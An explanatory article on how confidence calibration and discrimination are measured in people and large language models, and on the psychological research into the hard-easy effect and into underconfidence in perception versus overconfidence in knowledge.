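# Does machine confidence behave differently on perception and recall than on reasoning?

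## What is confidence, and how is its accuracy measured?

In psychology and machine learning, confidence is a judgement of how likely one's own answer is to be right. Steyvers and Peters (2025), in *Metacognition and Uncertainty Communication in Humans and Large Language Models*, treat it as an explicit evaluation of a choice. They distinguish it from uncertainty, the broader internal sense of what might be true, which a person may never put into words. A student or chatbot that answers "Canberra" and adds "90% sure" has expressed confidence.

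In 1906 W. Ernest Cooke, the government astronomer of Western Australia, urged forecasters to attach a number to every weather prediction. In *Calibration of Probabilities* (1976), Lichtenstein, Fischhoff and Phillips reviewed the experiments done since then and found that experienced weather forecasters judged their own accuracy quite well, while most other people overestimated how much they knew. Psychologists have since reported that the error depends on the task. People often seem underconfident about what they see and on easy questions, but overconfident about what they know and on hard questions. The same issue now arises for large language models, which generate text piece by piece, and for multimodal models, which also take images. Comparing them with people requires measures that work for both.

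### Calibration and its errors

An answerer is calibrated when confidence matches accuracy: of all the answers given at 80%, 80% are right. Guo, Pleiss and colleagues (2017), in *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks*, write the condition for perfect calibration as

P(right | confidence = p) = p, for every p between 0 and 1,

where the bar means "given that". Calibration belongs to a body of answers, never to one. Lichtenstein and colleagues point out that a statement someone rated at 70% may prove false without discrediting the rating, but if only 25 of 10,000 such statements prove true, something is wrong with the rater.

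The simplest measure of error has a sign:

overconfidence = mean confidence − proportion correct.

A positive result means overconfidence, and a negative one means underconfidence. Michael, BenShushan and colleagues (2026) borrowed this formula from psychology and applied it to eleven models in *Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models*.

Suppose someone answers twenty easy quiz questions and reports 80% confidence in every answer. Nineteen are right, or 95%, so the score is 80 − 95 = −15 points, which is underconfidence. The same person then takes a hard quiz, reports 80% confidence in all twenty answers, and gets twelve right, or 60%. The score is now 80 − 60 = +20 points, which is overconfidence, even though the reported confidence hasn't changed. If a researcher pools the two quizzes, 31 of 40 answers are right, or 77.5%, and the person looks almost perfectly calibrated, at +2.5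 points.

Errors can also cancel within a single test. If ten answers at 60% confidence include nine right ones, and ten answers at 90% include only six, mean confidence and accuracy are both 75% and the signed score is zero, although every report was off by 30 points. Expected calibration error, or ECE, catches this. One sorts the answers into bins of similar confidence, takes the gap between average confidence and accuracy in each bin, drops the sign, and averages the gaps in proportion to the number of answers in each bin:

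ECE = Σ (n_b / N) × |accuracy_b − confidence_b|,

where n_b is the number of answers in bin b and N the total. Here ECE is 0.30. The price of dropping the sign is that an ECE of 0.15 could mean too much confidence or too little, so anyone asking about the direction of the error needs both numbers.

Confidence can be accurate on average even when individual estimates are far off. In *Quantifying uncert-AI-nty* (Cash, Oppenheimer and colleagues, 2025), 502 people predicted the winners of a week's American football games and then estimated how many they had got right. On average, they predicted 60.6% of games correctly and estimated 58.7%, a gap of under two points. But a typical person's estimate was 15.7 points too high or too low. ChatGPT-3.5, which made the same predictions over nine weeks, was overconfident by less than a point on average but off by 9.4 points in a typical week.

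A calibration error is not always a mistake. Steyvers and Peters note that a person may do best to raise or lower their confidence when some errors have worse consequences than others, for instance when a confident error would be especially harmful.

### Discrimination

Calibration doesn't measure how well confidence identifies which answers a user should check. If ten answers each have 80% confidence and eight are right, calibration is perfect, but a user can't tell from the confidence which two are wrong because it is the same for all ten. Telling them apart requires discrimination, the degree to which confidence is higher on right answers than on wrong ones. Psychologists also call this resolution or metacognitive sensitivity.

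The usual measure is the Type-2 AUROC, the area under the Type-2 receiver operating characteristic curve. ("Type 1" refers to the original task and "Type 2" to judging one's own answers.) Fleming and Lau (2014) explain how to build the curve in *How to measure metacognition*. For each confidence cut-off, it plots the share of right answers above the cut-off against the share of wrong answers above it. The area under the curve equals the chance that a randomly chosen right answer received higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one, with ties counting half. A value of 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. For example, suppose three right answers have confidence of 90%, 80% and 70%, and two wrong ones have 80% and 60%. Of the six right-wrong pairs, the right answer has higher confidence in four, equal confidence in one and lower confidence in one, so the area is 4.5/6 = 0.75.

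Confidence can discriminate well between right and wrong answers and still be badly calibrated. Fleming and Lau imagine a person who gets 60% of a quiz right and is 90% confident in each right answer and 80% confident in each wrong one. Her confidence separates the two perfectly, but it averages 86%, so she is overconfident by 26 points. Servajean and Servajean (2026), in *Measuring (some aspects of) the metacognition of AI*, give a more extreme example, with 100% confidence in right answers and 99% in wrong ones.

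Some studies report the Brier score, which mixes the two qualities. It is the average squared difference between confidence and outcome, counting a right answer as 1 and a wrong one as 0, and lower is better. It splits into three parts:

Brier score = outcome variance + calibration error − resolution.

The outcome variance is c(1 − c), where c is the proportion correct, so the score depends on how hard the questions were as well as on the quality of the confidence. All the measures, applied to the cases so far:

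| Confidence reported | Proportion correct | Overconfidence | ECE | Type-2 AUROC | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 80% on every answer (easy quiz) | 95% | −15 points | 0.15 | 0.5 | 0.07 |
| 80% on every answer (hard quiz) | 60% | +20 points | 0.20 | 0.5 | 0.28 |
| 80% on every answer | 80% | 0 | 0 | 0.5 | 0.16 |
| 90% when right, 80% when wrong | 60% | +26 points | 0.38 | 1 | 0.26 |

The Type-2 AUROC tends to rise with accuracy on the task itself, which is a significant weakness when comparing tasks. Fleming and Lau give the extreme case of someone guessing blindly between two options, who is right half the time by luck and cannot tell the lucky guesses from the unlucky ones. To correct for this, psychologists favour a measure called meta-d′. It builds on d′, which expresses how well the answerer tells two kinds of stimulus apart, in units of standard deviation. Meta-d′ is the d′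 that an ideal rater would need to produce the observed confidence ratings. Dividing meta-d′ by d′ gives the efficiency of the ratings, with 1 meaning that they use all the information that went into the answers.

Servajean and Servajean tried both measures on three language models and three two-choice tasks, with at least 10,000 trials for each combination. For GPT-5 and DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp, the Type-2 AUROC rose and fell with d′ across tasks, while efficiency did not differ significantly. These models had a higher AUROC on some tasks because those tasks were easier for them, not because they judged themselves better, and the AUROC alone can't distinguish the two. Meta-d′ suits two-choice tasks, but its assumptions become doubtful for open questions, so much of the research on models still relies on AUROC.

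### Ways of asking

The form of a question limits the range of confidence a person can sensibly report. In an example from Lichtenstein and colleagues, a person who answers the open question "What is absinthe?" can give any probability from 0 to 100% that the answer is right. If the question instead offers two choices, a precious stone or a liqueur, the person picks one and rates it from 50% to 100%, since anyone below 50% should have picked the other. With four choices, the lowest sensible rating for the favoured answer is 25%.

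A confidence of 50% means pure guessing on a two-choice question but is a fairly strong claim on an open one. The 50% minimum on two-choice questions also limits which errors can appear. Juslin, Winman and Olsson (2000) observe in *Naive Empiricism and Dogmatism in Confidence Research* that, on the 50–100% scale, a person who gets half the questions right can only be calibrated or overconfident, and one who gets them all right can only be calibrated or underconfident.

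Researchers can also request a probability for every option. These should add up to 100%, but with language models they often do not. *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses* (2026) had models rate the four options of multiple-choice questions. The average totals were roughly 198% to 315% when each option was presented as the model's own answer, and 135% to 243% when it was presented as the user's. Michael and colleagues, who also asked for a probability on each option, divided each number by the total whenever the total was not 100%. That is reasonable, but it can turn an overconfident report into an underconfident one, because an 80% from a set that adds up to 200% becomes 40%.

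Another choice is whether to ask for confidence in each answer or for an estimate of the total number correct. Gigerenzer, Hoffrage and Kleinbölting (1991), in *Probabilistic Mental Models*, predicted and found a systematic difference between responses to "How sure are you of this answer?" and "How many of the last 50 questions do you think you answered correctly?" They argue that people draw on facts about the subject, such as cities, for the first question and on their record on similar quizzes for the second. A single total also can't measure discrimination, which requires a rating for every answer.

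The timing of a confidence estimate also matters. Before a task, a person can judge only from the topic and their past performance; afterwards, they can also draw on the experience of having done it. Cash and colleagues collected estimates at both points. Similarly, researchers can ask a language model for a numerical estimate before it answers, along with the answer, or in a later message, when the model's own answer is already part of the text it is responding to.

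### Two readings of a model's confidence

A person's confidence is accessible mainly through what the person reports or does. A model offers a further reading. Stated confidence is the probability it gives in words or numbers when asked. Answer-probability confidence comes from the calculation that produces the answer. Before it emits each token (a word or part of one), a language model computes a raw score, or logit, for every token it could emit. A function called softmax turns the logits z into probabilities:

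p_k = exp(z_k) / Σ_j exp(z_j).

If the options A, B, C and D have logits of 2, 1, 0 and 0, softmax over those four gives A a probability of about 61%, which a researcher can take as the model's confidence in A. For open questions, researchers can use a workaround called P(True). The model answers, a follow-up prompt asks whether the answer is true or false, and the researcher records the probability the model assigns to "true". Steyvers and Peters also describe asking the same question repeatedly and measuring how often the answers agree, which requires neither logits nor a stated number.

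A model's stated confidence can differ from the probability it assigns to its answer, so a result about one doesn't necessarily apply to the other. Steyvers and Peters give an example of each. GPT-3.5's answer probabilities on a multiple-choice exam had an ECE of 0.115 and a Type-2 AUROC of 0.778. GPT-4.1 mini's stated confidence on short trivia questions, after special training in reporting confidence, had an ECE of 0.07 and a Type-2 AUROC of 0.83. The second result is better on both measures, but the two examples also differ in model, task and training, so we can't tell from them whether the kind of confidence made the difference.

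### Kinds of task

Experiments on confidence use four broad kinds of task. In a perceptual task, the answerer judges a stimulus that is present, for example by saying which of two patches is brighter. In a recognition task, the answerer identifies an item or says whether they have encountered it before. In a recall task, they answer from stored facts with little or no inference, for example by naming the capital of Australia. In a reasoning task, such as a logic puzzle, they must work out the answer in several steps. Forecasts like the football predictions fit none of these kinds well, since the answer does not yet exist.

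Recall and reasoning are hard to separate even in people. Gigerenzer and colleagues give the example of asking whether Heidelberg or Bonn has more inhabitants. People who remember both populations can recall the answer, but others have to infer it from clues, such as whether a city has a team in the top football league. In 1988–89, that clue pointed to the larger West German city in 91% of the cases where it applied. They cite an estimate that people solve only about 19% of general-knowledge questions by memory and elementary logic alone, which means that trivia quizzes, psychology's standard test of what people know, largely test inference.

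The labels are even harder to apply to machines. A text model has no senses, so it can compare two patches only from a description or a pair of numbers, which makes the task reading or arithmetic. The nearest thing to perception is judging the text itself, as in one of Servajean and Servajean's tasks, where the model had to decide whether a "the" was missing from a sentence. Multimodal models do receive the picture, but naming the bird in it also takes stored knowledge. A memory question such as "Have you met this before?" might refer to the conversation or to the training data.

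Trivia questions are not a clean test of recall either. Michael and colleagues tested models on two sets of trivia questions and on logic problems from a law-school admission test, and prompted the models to reason step by step on every question. This written reasoning, called chain of thought, may turn a question that looks like recall into one of inference, and we can't tell from the dataset's name whether a model recalled an answer or inferred it.

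The effect of the kind of task on how well confidence fits accuracy therefore has to be separated from the effect of difficulty. Steyvers and Peters write that, in people, some of the processes behind confidence may be common to perception, memory and thought while others may be specific to one of them, so an effect of kind is plausible. But the two quizzes above show how easily an effect of difficulty can be mistaken for one of kind. If the easy quiz had tested recall and the hard one reasoning, the person would have seemed underconfident about facts and overconfident about inferences, even though they judged both kinds of task in the same way. To isolate the effect of kind, a researcher has to compare tasks on which the same answerer is about equally accurate, and isolating the effect of difficulty requires varying it within one kind of task. In both cases, the researcher has to use the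 accuracy of the person or model being tested, because, as Michael and colleagues point out, problems that people find hard can be easy for a model, and the reverse.

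## Why are people overconfident on hard questions and underconfident on easy ones?

In the mid-1970s Sarah Lichtenstein and Baruch Fischhoff, psychologists at the Oregon Research Institute, tested whether people who know more are better at judging how much they know. They summarised the experiments in the 1976 review by Lichtenstein and colleagues and published them in full in 1977. In each experiment, volunteers chose between two answers and then rated how likely their choice was to be right, from 50% to 100%.

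In some nearly impossible tasks, volunteers judged whether a European or an Asian child had drawn a sketch, or whether a share price would be up or down three weeks after the end of a chart. They got 53% right on the sketches and 47% on the share prices, and their confidence bore no relation to their accuracy. A little knowledge improved both accuracy and calibration. People who had studied ten labelled samples of European and American handwriting correctly identified 71% of new samples, and they were much better calibrated than people who had studied unlabelled samples and got 51%.

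The two psychologists sorted general-knowledge questions by how many participants got them right, and participants by how many questions they got right. Among 50 doctoral students in psychology, the most knowledgeable were substantially underconfident on the easiest questions, and the least knowledgeable were substantially overconfident on the hardest. This is called the hard-easy effect. Juslin and colleagues put the point where overconfidence gives way to underconfidence in the 1977 data at about 75% correct, though in *How Well Do Probability Experts Assess Probabilities?*, Lichtenstein and Fischhoff (1980) cite their own earlier estimate as about 80%.

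The volunteers were more confident on easier tests, but they didn't adjust their confidence enough to match their accuracy. Across 16 experiments, mean confidence and accuracy had a correlation of 0.91, but accuracy ranged from 43% to 92% while mean confidence ranged only from 65% to 86%. To be calibrated on a hard test, a person has to give many ratings of 50% and 60% and few of 90% and 100%, and on an easy test the reverse.

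Familiarity with the subject made no visible difference to calibration when the questions were equally difficult. Psychology graduate students got 76% right on both psychology and general knowledge questions, and they were equally well calibrated on both.

### Confidence that moves less than accuracy

Any confidence that follows accuracy too weakly will produce this pattern. Suppose that

stated confidence = 0.75 + 0.4 × (accuracy − 0.75).

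On questions that people get right 95% of the time, their confidence is 83%, which is 12 points too low. On questions that they get right 55% of the time, it is 67%, which is 12 points too high. Confidence matches accuracy at 75%. A single rule produces both errors, without any general tendency towards overconfidence or underconfidence.

Underconfidence on easy questions is a problem for theories in which the bias runs one way. A popular explanation of overconfidence is that people search their memories for evidence in favour of the answer they have already chosen. Juslin and colleagues ask whether people are supposed to start searching for evidence against that answer once accuracy passes 75%.

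Erev, Wallsten and Budescu proposed in 1994 that random error in people's judgements could explain the pattern. When two quantities are imperfectly correlated, extreme values of one tend to go with less extreme values of the other, which statisticians call regression to the mean. For example, very tall parents tend to have children who are tall, but shorter than they are. If confidence is a noisy signal of accuracy, it will tend to be less extreme than accuracy on the hardest and easiest questions, so people will look overconfident on the hard ones and underconfident on the easy ones.

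Regression can happen even when a person's judgement is good. Suppose someone usually gets 75% of questions right and can only vaguely tell which ones are easier or harder than usual. Her best estimate for each question stays near 75%, and the more reliable her sense of difficulty is, the further the estimate moves from 75%. The 0.4 in the formula could represent that reliability. She is calibrated when we group her answers by confidence, but when we group the same answers by difficulty, she is underconfident on the easy questions and overconfident on the hard ones.

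Real people do worse than she does. The twelve untrained volunteers in the 1980 experiment reported 100% confidence in 22.4% of their answers, but only 85% of those answers were right. Part of this error may come from turning a feeling into a number. If people have sensible estimates but report them imprecisely, some of the reports of 100% will come from people whose underlying estimate was lower.

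Lichtenstein and Fischhoff also tried introspection. They observe that a person recognizes an easy question only by feeling inclined to give it a high probability, and has no other sign that it is easy. Correcting for difficulty would take a second step, such as thinking "I'm fairly sure, but this looks like a hard question, so I should lower my rating". Both tracked difficulty better than most people in the experiment, but neither was aware of taking such a step.

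### Misleading questions

Gigerenzer, Hoffrage and Kleinbölting attribute much of this pattern to how test questions are chosen. In their account, confidence in an inferred answer reflects how often the clue behind it, such as a city's football team, gives the right answer in the world at large. But people who write quizzes like surprising facts, and a fact is often surprising because the usual clue suggests the wrong answer. Lichtenstein and colleagues had already warned against such questions, giving the example of whether potatoes are native to Ireland or Bolivia. Someone who associates potatoes with Ireland will be confident and wrong. A test full of these questions is hard and makes people look overconfident, even if their confidence would match their accuracy on an ordinary set of questions.

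The remedy is to define a population, such as all German cities with more than 100,000 inhabitants, and draw the questions from it at random. If the theory is right, people should be about as confident on these questions as on a quiz writer's, but get more of them right. Early studies of this kind did find almost no overconfidence. Griffin and Tversky objected in 1992 that the random questions were easier. In the study by Gigerenzer and his colleagues, people got 72% of the city questions right but only 53% of the general-knowledge questions, so the hard-easy effect alone could explain the difference in overconfidence. When Griffin and Tversky tested people on three topics about American states, with accuracies of 68%, 51% and 49%, they found overconfidence again.

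By 1998 there were enough studies to test the objection. Juslin and colleagues gathered 95 sets of results from selected questions and 35 from randomly sampled ones, counting a set as selected unless the study explicitly described random sampling. Mean confidence was 73% in both groups, but accuracy was 64% on the selected questions and 72% on the random ones. Overconfidence was therefore 9 points on the selected questions and 1 point on the random ones. When they compared only sets with the same accuracy, averaging 65%, overconfidence was 10 points on the selected questions and 5 on the random ones. The way questions are chosen therefore affects overconfidence even when difficulty is equal.

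The hard-easy effect was smaller on random questions, but it did not disappear. The slope of overconfidence plotted against accuracy measures the effect. A slope of 0 means that confidence rises as much as accuracy does, and a slope of −1 means that confidence doesn't change with accuracy. The formula with the 0.4 coefficient gives a slope of −0.6. The slope was −0.72 for selected questions and −0.53 for random ones. Misleading questions therefore account for most of the average overconfidence in these quiz studies, but for a much smaller part of the hard-easy effect.

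### Errors in the measurement

Some of the remaining effect comes from the rating scale. On a scale from 50% to 100%, a person who feels certain can misreport only downwards, while someone who is guessing can misreport only upwards. Random slips therefore lower average confidence on easy tests and raise it on hard ones. Juslin and colleagues used their own laboratory's data to estimate the variance of these slips at 0.02, or a typical slip of about 14 points. They calculated that slips of this size alone would produce a slope of −0.22, with 6 points of overconfidence on a test where people get half the answers right and 6 points of underconfidence on one where they get them all right.

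Another part of the effect arises because the overconfidence score is confidence minus accuracy, so a researcher who plots it against accuracy is using the same number twice. Suppose someone rates every answer at 75%, would get 75% right in the long run, and takes two tests of 20 questions that are equally difficult for her. On one she is lucky and gets 17 right, or 85%, which makes her underconfident by 10 points. On the other she gets 13 right, or 65%, which makes her overconfident by 10 points. Differences of this size are common, since the standard deviation of her score is 9.7 points. If the researcher uses her scores to label the first test easy and the second hard, she will appear to show the hard-easy effect, even though her results differ only by chance.

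In 1999, Klayman, Soll and colleagues divided the questions into two halves and used one to estimate accuracy and the other to estimate overconfidence, so that a lucky run could not affect both estimates. With this remedy, they no longer found a significant hard-easy effect across eight topics.

Juslin and colleagues applied both corrections to 17 sets of random questions from their own laboratory. The table gives the slopes with their 95% margins of error:

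| Questions and correction | Slope of overconfidence against accuracy |
|---|---|
| Selected questions, all studies | −0.72 ± 0.10 |
| Random questions, all studies | −0.53 ± 0.15 |
| Random questions, own laboratory | −0.63 ± 0.31 |
| Same, corrected for the ends of the scale | −0.41 ± 0.31 |
| Same, corrected for the double use of accuracy | −0.42 ± 0.27 |
| Same, with both corrections | −0.20 ± 0.27 |

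With both corrections, the predicted error is 3 points of overconfidence at 50% accuracy and 6 points of underconfidence at 100%. They conclude that the hard-easy effect is almost eliminated. The estimate supports that, but the slope's margin of error is wide, from −0.47 to +0.07, so the true effect could be absent or nearly as large as the uncorrected slope for random questions. They also advise caution, because each correction relies on its own assumptions and the errors may add up.

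### Why nearly everyone shows the effect

Merkle, in *The disutility of the hard-easy effect in choice confidence*, takes the argument about artefacts further and proves that almost any judge will show the effect. The proof starts from covariance, which is negative when one quantity tends to fall as another rises. Write A for accuracy on a test and C for mean confidence. The hard-easy effect is then a negative covariance between A and C − A across tests, and

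cov(A, C − A) = cov(A, C) − var(A).

The right-hand side is negative whenever

sd(C) × corr(A, C) < sd(A),

where sd is the standard deviation and corr the correlation. A correlation can't exceed 1, so it is enough for confidence to vary less from test to test than accuracy does. On two-choice questions that is likely from the start, because each answer counts as 0 or 1 towards accuracy while its rating can only lie between 0.5 and 1.

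To find out how often the condition holds, Merkle uses a simple model of a judge. For each question the judge has a perfectly calibrated private estimate, t, of the chance of being right, and reports it with a random error of variance σ². All the tests draw their questions from the same pool. In this model the condition holds if

σ² < the average of t(1 − t).

The quantity t(1 − t) measures how much luck goes into an answer. It is 0.25 for a pure guess and 0 for a certainty. If the private estimates are spread evenly between 50% and 100%, t(1 − t) averages 0.167. Estimates of σ² from real experiments lie between about 0.015 and 0.03, far below the limit.

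A perfect judge, whose σ² is zero, therefore shows the hard-easy effect. So does a judge whose confidence has nothing to do with the questions, such as a student who races through a 45-minute experiment in three minutes, because the correlation is then zero and the condition holds automatically. The only exceptions in the model are tests on which the judge is nearly certain about every question, and nobody would use those to study confidence. Merkle concludes that the effect can't be used to decide between theories of confidence, since any theory that fits the data reasonably well will predict it.

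In some reported cases, people were more overconfident on an easy test than on a hard one. Gigerenzer and his colleagues pointed to four such reversals in two earlier studies. Merkle replies that a trend across many tests can easily include a pair that goes the other way.

However, the proof establishes whether the slope is negative and gives much less information about how steep it should be. The tests in the model all come from one pool, so they differ in difficulty only by chance, but a researcher can build tests that differ a great deal. Suppose their true difficulty has a standard deviation of 15 points. With 20 questions per test, luck adds a standard deviation of about 10 points, and a perfect judge shows a slope of about −0.3. With 250 questions per test, luck adds less than 3 points and the slope shrinks to about −0.03. A steep slope on long tests of clearly different difficulty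 would therefore be evidence of something more than luck.

### Setting the difficulty in advance

Researchers can avoid using accuracy twice by deciding which questions are hard before participants answer them. Lichtenstein and Fischhoff did this in 1980, after acknowledging that their earlier method had exaggerated the effect. They used 500 questions in which people compared two populations, two distances or the dates of two events, and assumed that a comparison is harder when the two numbers are closer together. They divided the larger number by the smaller and called a question easy if the ratio was above the median of 1.84. The rule worked, since participants got 81.4% of the easy questions right and 57.8% of the hard ones.

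The hard-easy effect was still there. Ten of the twelve untrained volunteers were underconfident on the easy questions, while the group as a whole was overconfident on the hard ones. Lichtenstein and Fischhoff divided the change in each person's confidence between the two sets by the change in accuracy, so a value of 1 would mean that confidence had changed as much as accuracy. The average was 0.37, equivalent to a slope of −0.63. With 250 questions in each set, luck can explain very little of the effect.

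They gave the same test to fifteen people who had earlier been trained in calibration and to eight experts, themselves included, who knew from the research about both the general overconfidence and the effect of difficulty. The trained group's ratio was 0.30, no better than that of the untrained volunteers. The experts did better, at 0.60, but they overcorrected for overconfidence and were 6.8 points underconfident over the whole test, while the untrained group was 5.7 points overconfident. Even when the experts said they were purely guessing on an easy question, they were right 59% of the time.

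The crossover also moved, from about 78% correct for the untrained volunteers to 63% for the trained group and 58% for the experts. People who are less confident in general become underconfident at a lower level of accuracy, so 75% is not a fixed boundary between hard and easy.

Pulford and Colman (1997), in *Overconfidence*, had 57 students answer 60 questions from the board game Trivial Pursuit, then used their scores to sort the questions into hard, medium and easy sets of 20. Another 150 students each answered one set. The questions were open-ended, such as "What flavour is Grand Marnier?", and the students could give any confidence from 0 to 100%.

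| Questions | Mean confidence | Accuracy | Overconfidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hard | 28.5% | 21.0% | +7.5 points |
| Medium | 48.0% | 57.5% | −9.5 points |
| Easy | 67.6% | 79.0% | −11.4 points |

Accuracy rose by 58 points from the hard set to the easy one and confidence rose by 39, or about 0.67 points for each point of accuracy. The students were already underconfident at 57.5% correct, and a straight line between the hard and medium results puts the crossover from overconfidence to underconfidence at about 37% correct. This is unsurprisingly lower than on two-choice questions, because a confidence scale that starts at zero allows ratings well below 50%. The difference is another reason not to assume that the 75% figure applies across different kinds of test.

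The overconfidence on hard questions also appeared only in the first half of the test. It was 13 points over the first five questions, 18 over the next five, and close to zero over the last ten. Telling students the right answer after each question made no significant difference, and Pulford and Colman suggest that people on a hard test notice for themselves how badly they are doing. But the later questions were different from the earlier ones, and that difference may have caused the drop.

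Neither experiment removes every artefact. Both used rating scales with ends, and neither drew its questions at random, although the secretaries who compiled the 1980 questions were told to avoid deceptive ones. Juslin and colleagues calculated that the ends of the scale contributed a slope of −0.22. If they contributed the same amount in 1980, a slope of about −0.4 would remain. This figure is rough because it applies an estimate from one group of people to another, but it suggests a real effect of moderate size.

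Even if the effect is real, it need not come from poor judgement. When people are asked which of two cities has more people, the usual clues fail more often if the populations are close, but people can't tell from the question that they are close. Someone who used every clue perfectly would still be overconfident on those questions and underconfident on the ones where the gap is large. To show that people misjudge difficulty, an experimenter has to vary difficulty in a way they can notice, use long tests, and avoid the ends of the scale. This is hard to do with trivia but easier with perceptual tasks, where the experimenter can control how alike two patches are.

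## Are people underconfident about what they see and overconfident about what they know?

In 1884 the philosopher Charles Sanders Peirce and his student Joseph Jastrow presented an experiment on touch in which they were the only subjects. One held a fingertip against the arm of a modified post-office scale while the other made the pressure slightly heavier and then lighter, or lighter and then heavier. The subject said which had happened and rated his confidence from 0 to 3, where 0 meant no preference for either answer.

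If the answers rated 0 had been pure guesses, about half would have been right. In *On Small Differences in Sensation*, Peirce and Jastrow report that Peirce was right on 62% of his 706 such answers and Jastrow on 70% of his 1,123. When Jastrow moved on to weights a third as large, he gave a 0 on 93% of trials and was still right on 67% of them.

Psychologists often cite this result as the source of the idea that people are underconfident about what they perceive. But it is weak evidence that perception differs from knowledge in this way. A scale from 0 to 3 doesn't give probabilities, so we can compare confidence with accuracy only at the ends of the scale. At the guessing end of a two-choice task, almost any mismatch between the two will look like underconfidence. The same thing happens with knowledge. When Lichtenstein and Fischhoff's experts said they were guessing on easy questions,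 they still did better than chance.

### The case for a difference

Later researchers asked people to give their confidence as a percentage. *The calibration and resolution of confidence in perceptual judgments* (Baranski and Petrusic, 1994) describes an early example from 1957. J. K. Adams showed people 40 words very briefly in varying light, and they wrote down each word they thought they had seen and rated their confidence in it. They were clearly underconfident.

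Robyn Dawes made the first direct comparison between perception and knowledge in 1980. He suspected that people overrate their intellects but don't realise how accurate their senses are. His participants were overconfident on knowledge questions, but they were overconfident in only one of his four perceptual experiments. In that one, they had to say which of two tones lasted longer. When the second tone was longer, they were right 80% of the time and well calibrated. When the first was longer, they were right only 63% of the time and were overconfident. Koriat, in *Subjective Confidence in Perceptual Judgments*, considers these results broadly in line with Dawes's idea but not conclusive.

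Gideon Keren found clearer support in 1988. His participants were overconfident on knowledge questions, but not when they judged a Landolt C (the ring with a gap that opticians use to test eyesight) or identified letters. Keren proposed that people are less overconfident the more a task resembles pure perception, but become overconfident again when the task also requires memory or inference, or involves an illusion. But his participants were less underconfident on the harder of two versions of the ring task, which suggests that difficulty might explain some of the difference between perception and knowledge.

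Björkman, Juslin and Winman (1993), in *Realism of confidence in sensory discrimination*, took the strongest position. They reported underconfidence throughout their perceptual tasks and proposed a theory to explain it. In their theory, a person senses a difference between two stimuli and uses a series of cut-offs to convert it into a percentage, with larger differences producing more confidence. The theory predicts underconfidence at every level of accuracy between 50% and 100%, so one clear case of overconfidence in a simple perceptual task would refute it.

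### Noisy senses and imperfect clues

In 1997 Peter Juslin and Henrik Olsson explained the contrast by distinguishing two sources of uncertainty. One is random noise in the nervous system, which makes the same stimulus feel slightly different from moment to moment. They called this Thurstonian uncertainty, after the psychologist Louis Thurstone. The other, which they called Brunswikian uncertainty after the psychologist Egon Brunswik, comes from inferring facts from imperfect clues, such as guessing that a city is large because it has a football team.

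The two sources produce different patterns of mistakes. Someone who can pick the longer of two nearly equal lines 70% of the time may answer differently when she sees the same pair again, and other people will make their mistakes on other occasions. Since random noise favours neither line, people should choose the longer one more than half the time on every pair. But when the usual clue to a quiz question is misleading, most people give the same wrong answer, and they will probably repeat it if asked again. The proportion who get a quiz question right can therefore be anything from 0 to 100%.

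They also produce different errors in confidence. Imperfect clues lead to overconfidence on tests with many misleading questions. Noise can cause underconfidence, because an answer that combines many noisy impressions is more reliable than any one of them. Suppose a person takes seven impressions of the two lines, each with a 75% chance of favouring the longer one, and goes with the majority. Her answer is right 93% of the time, but on average only about 76% of the impressions support it. If she reports that share as her confidence, she will be underconfident by about 17 points.

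Juslin and Olsson concluded that perception and knowledge need separate models of confidence. Gigerenzer and his colleagues had already argued that perception has no special status, because people infer what they see from clues too. They argued that perceptual tasks will produce overconfidence if researchers choose illusions, just as quizzes do when they are full of misleading questions.

### Overconfidence about what people see

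Baranski and Petrusic tried to produce both underconfidence and overconfidence in the same perceptual task by changing only its difficulty. Students saw two short vertical lines on a screen, one on each side of a central marker, and judged which was nearer to the marker or farther from it. The lines stayed on the screen until the student answered, so the task required no memory. The experimenters set the difficulty in advance by varying the ratio of the two distances, and ratios closer to 1 were harder.

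In their first experiment, five graduate students aimed for accuracy and five others had to answer within 450 milliseconds. In the second, twenty undergraduates judged a harder set of pairs without a deadline, and half learned after each answer whether it was right. The table gives the easiest and hardest pairs for each group. It leaves out the 7–10% of trials on which students thought they had made a mistake and so gave a rating below 50%.

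| Group | Ratio of distances | Accuracy | Mean confidence | Overconfidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Working for accuracy | 1.10 | 97.7% | 91.1% | −6.6 points |
| Working for accuracy | 1.03 | 79.6% | 78.3% | −1.3 points |
| Working to a deadline | 1.10 | 89.0% | 88.4% | −0.6 points |
| Working to a deadline | 1.03 | 61.7% | 74.7% | +13.0 points |
| Harder pairs, no feedback | 1.07 | 88.7% | 81.0% | −7.7 points |
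| Harder pairs, no feedback | 1.01 | 58.9% | 75.8% | +16.9 points |
| Harder pairs, feedback | 1.07 | 86.9% | 86.3% | −0.6 points |
| Harder pairs, feedback | 1.01 | 59.0% | 81.5% | +22.5 points |

Baranski and Petrusic found that students who worked for accuracy were underconfident about what they saw, but harder judgements in the same task produced substantial overconfidence. In the group with harder pairs and no feedback, accuracy rose by 30 points from the hardest pairs to the easiest, but confidence rose by only 5, or 0.17 points for each point of accuracy. That is less than half the 0.37 that Lichtenstein and Fischhoff found for untrained volunteers.

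As with the comparisons of cities, even an ideal observer who couldn't reliably tell the hard pairs from the easy ones would show some of this pattern. But an ideal observer's errors in confidence would cancel out over the whole test, while the students were overconfident on average, by 3.5 points without feedback and 9.7 points with it. Feedback made them better at telling their right answers from their wrong ones, but it didn't improve their calibration.

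An illusion also contributed to the overconfidence. When two lines were both far from the marker and differed very little in distance, students strongly tended to judge the left one as farther away. They were right 87% of the time when it was farther and only 26% of the time when it wasn't. Their confidence was about the same in both cases, so they were overconfident by 52 points when the left line wasn't farther. This is the perceptual equivalent of a misleading quiz question. On an equally fine comparison close to the marker, students were right more than half the time whichever line was farther, but they were still overconfident by 11 points in one arrangement and 23 in the other. The illusion therefore increased the overconfidence but wasn't its only cause.

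A third experiment found the same trend in a different task. Ten graduate students saw a square for 50 milliseconds and had to say whether a tiny gap in its outline was on the left or the right. They were overconfident by 9.6 points at positions where they detected the gap 63% of the time, and almost perfectly calibrated where they detected it 78% of the time. This evidence is weaker because the experimenters sorted the positions by accuracy afterwards, so luck can inflate the effect.

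These results contradict the theory that people can only be underconfident about perception. That theory also predicts that people who say they are guessing will do better than chance, but students working to a deadline were right about half the time when they reported 50% confidence. Baranski and Petrusic argue that the results are also a problem for Gigerenzer's theory, which explains neither the underconfidence on easy pairs nor the overconfidence on hard pairs that contain no illusion.

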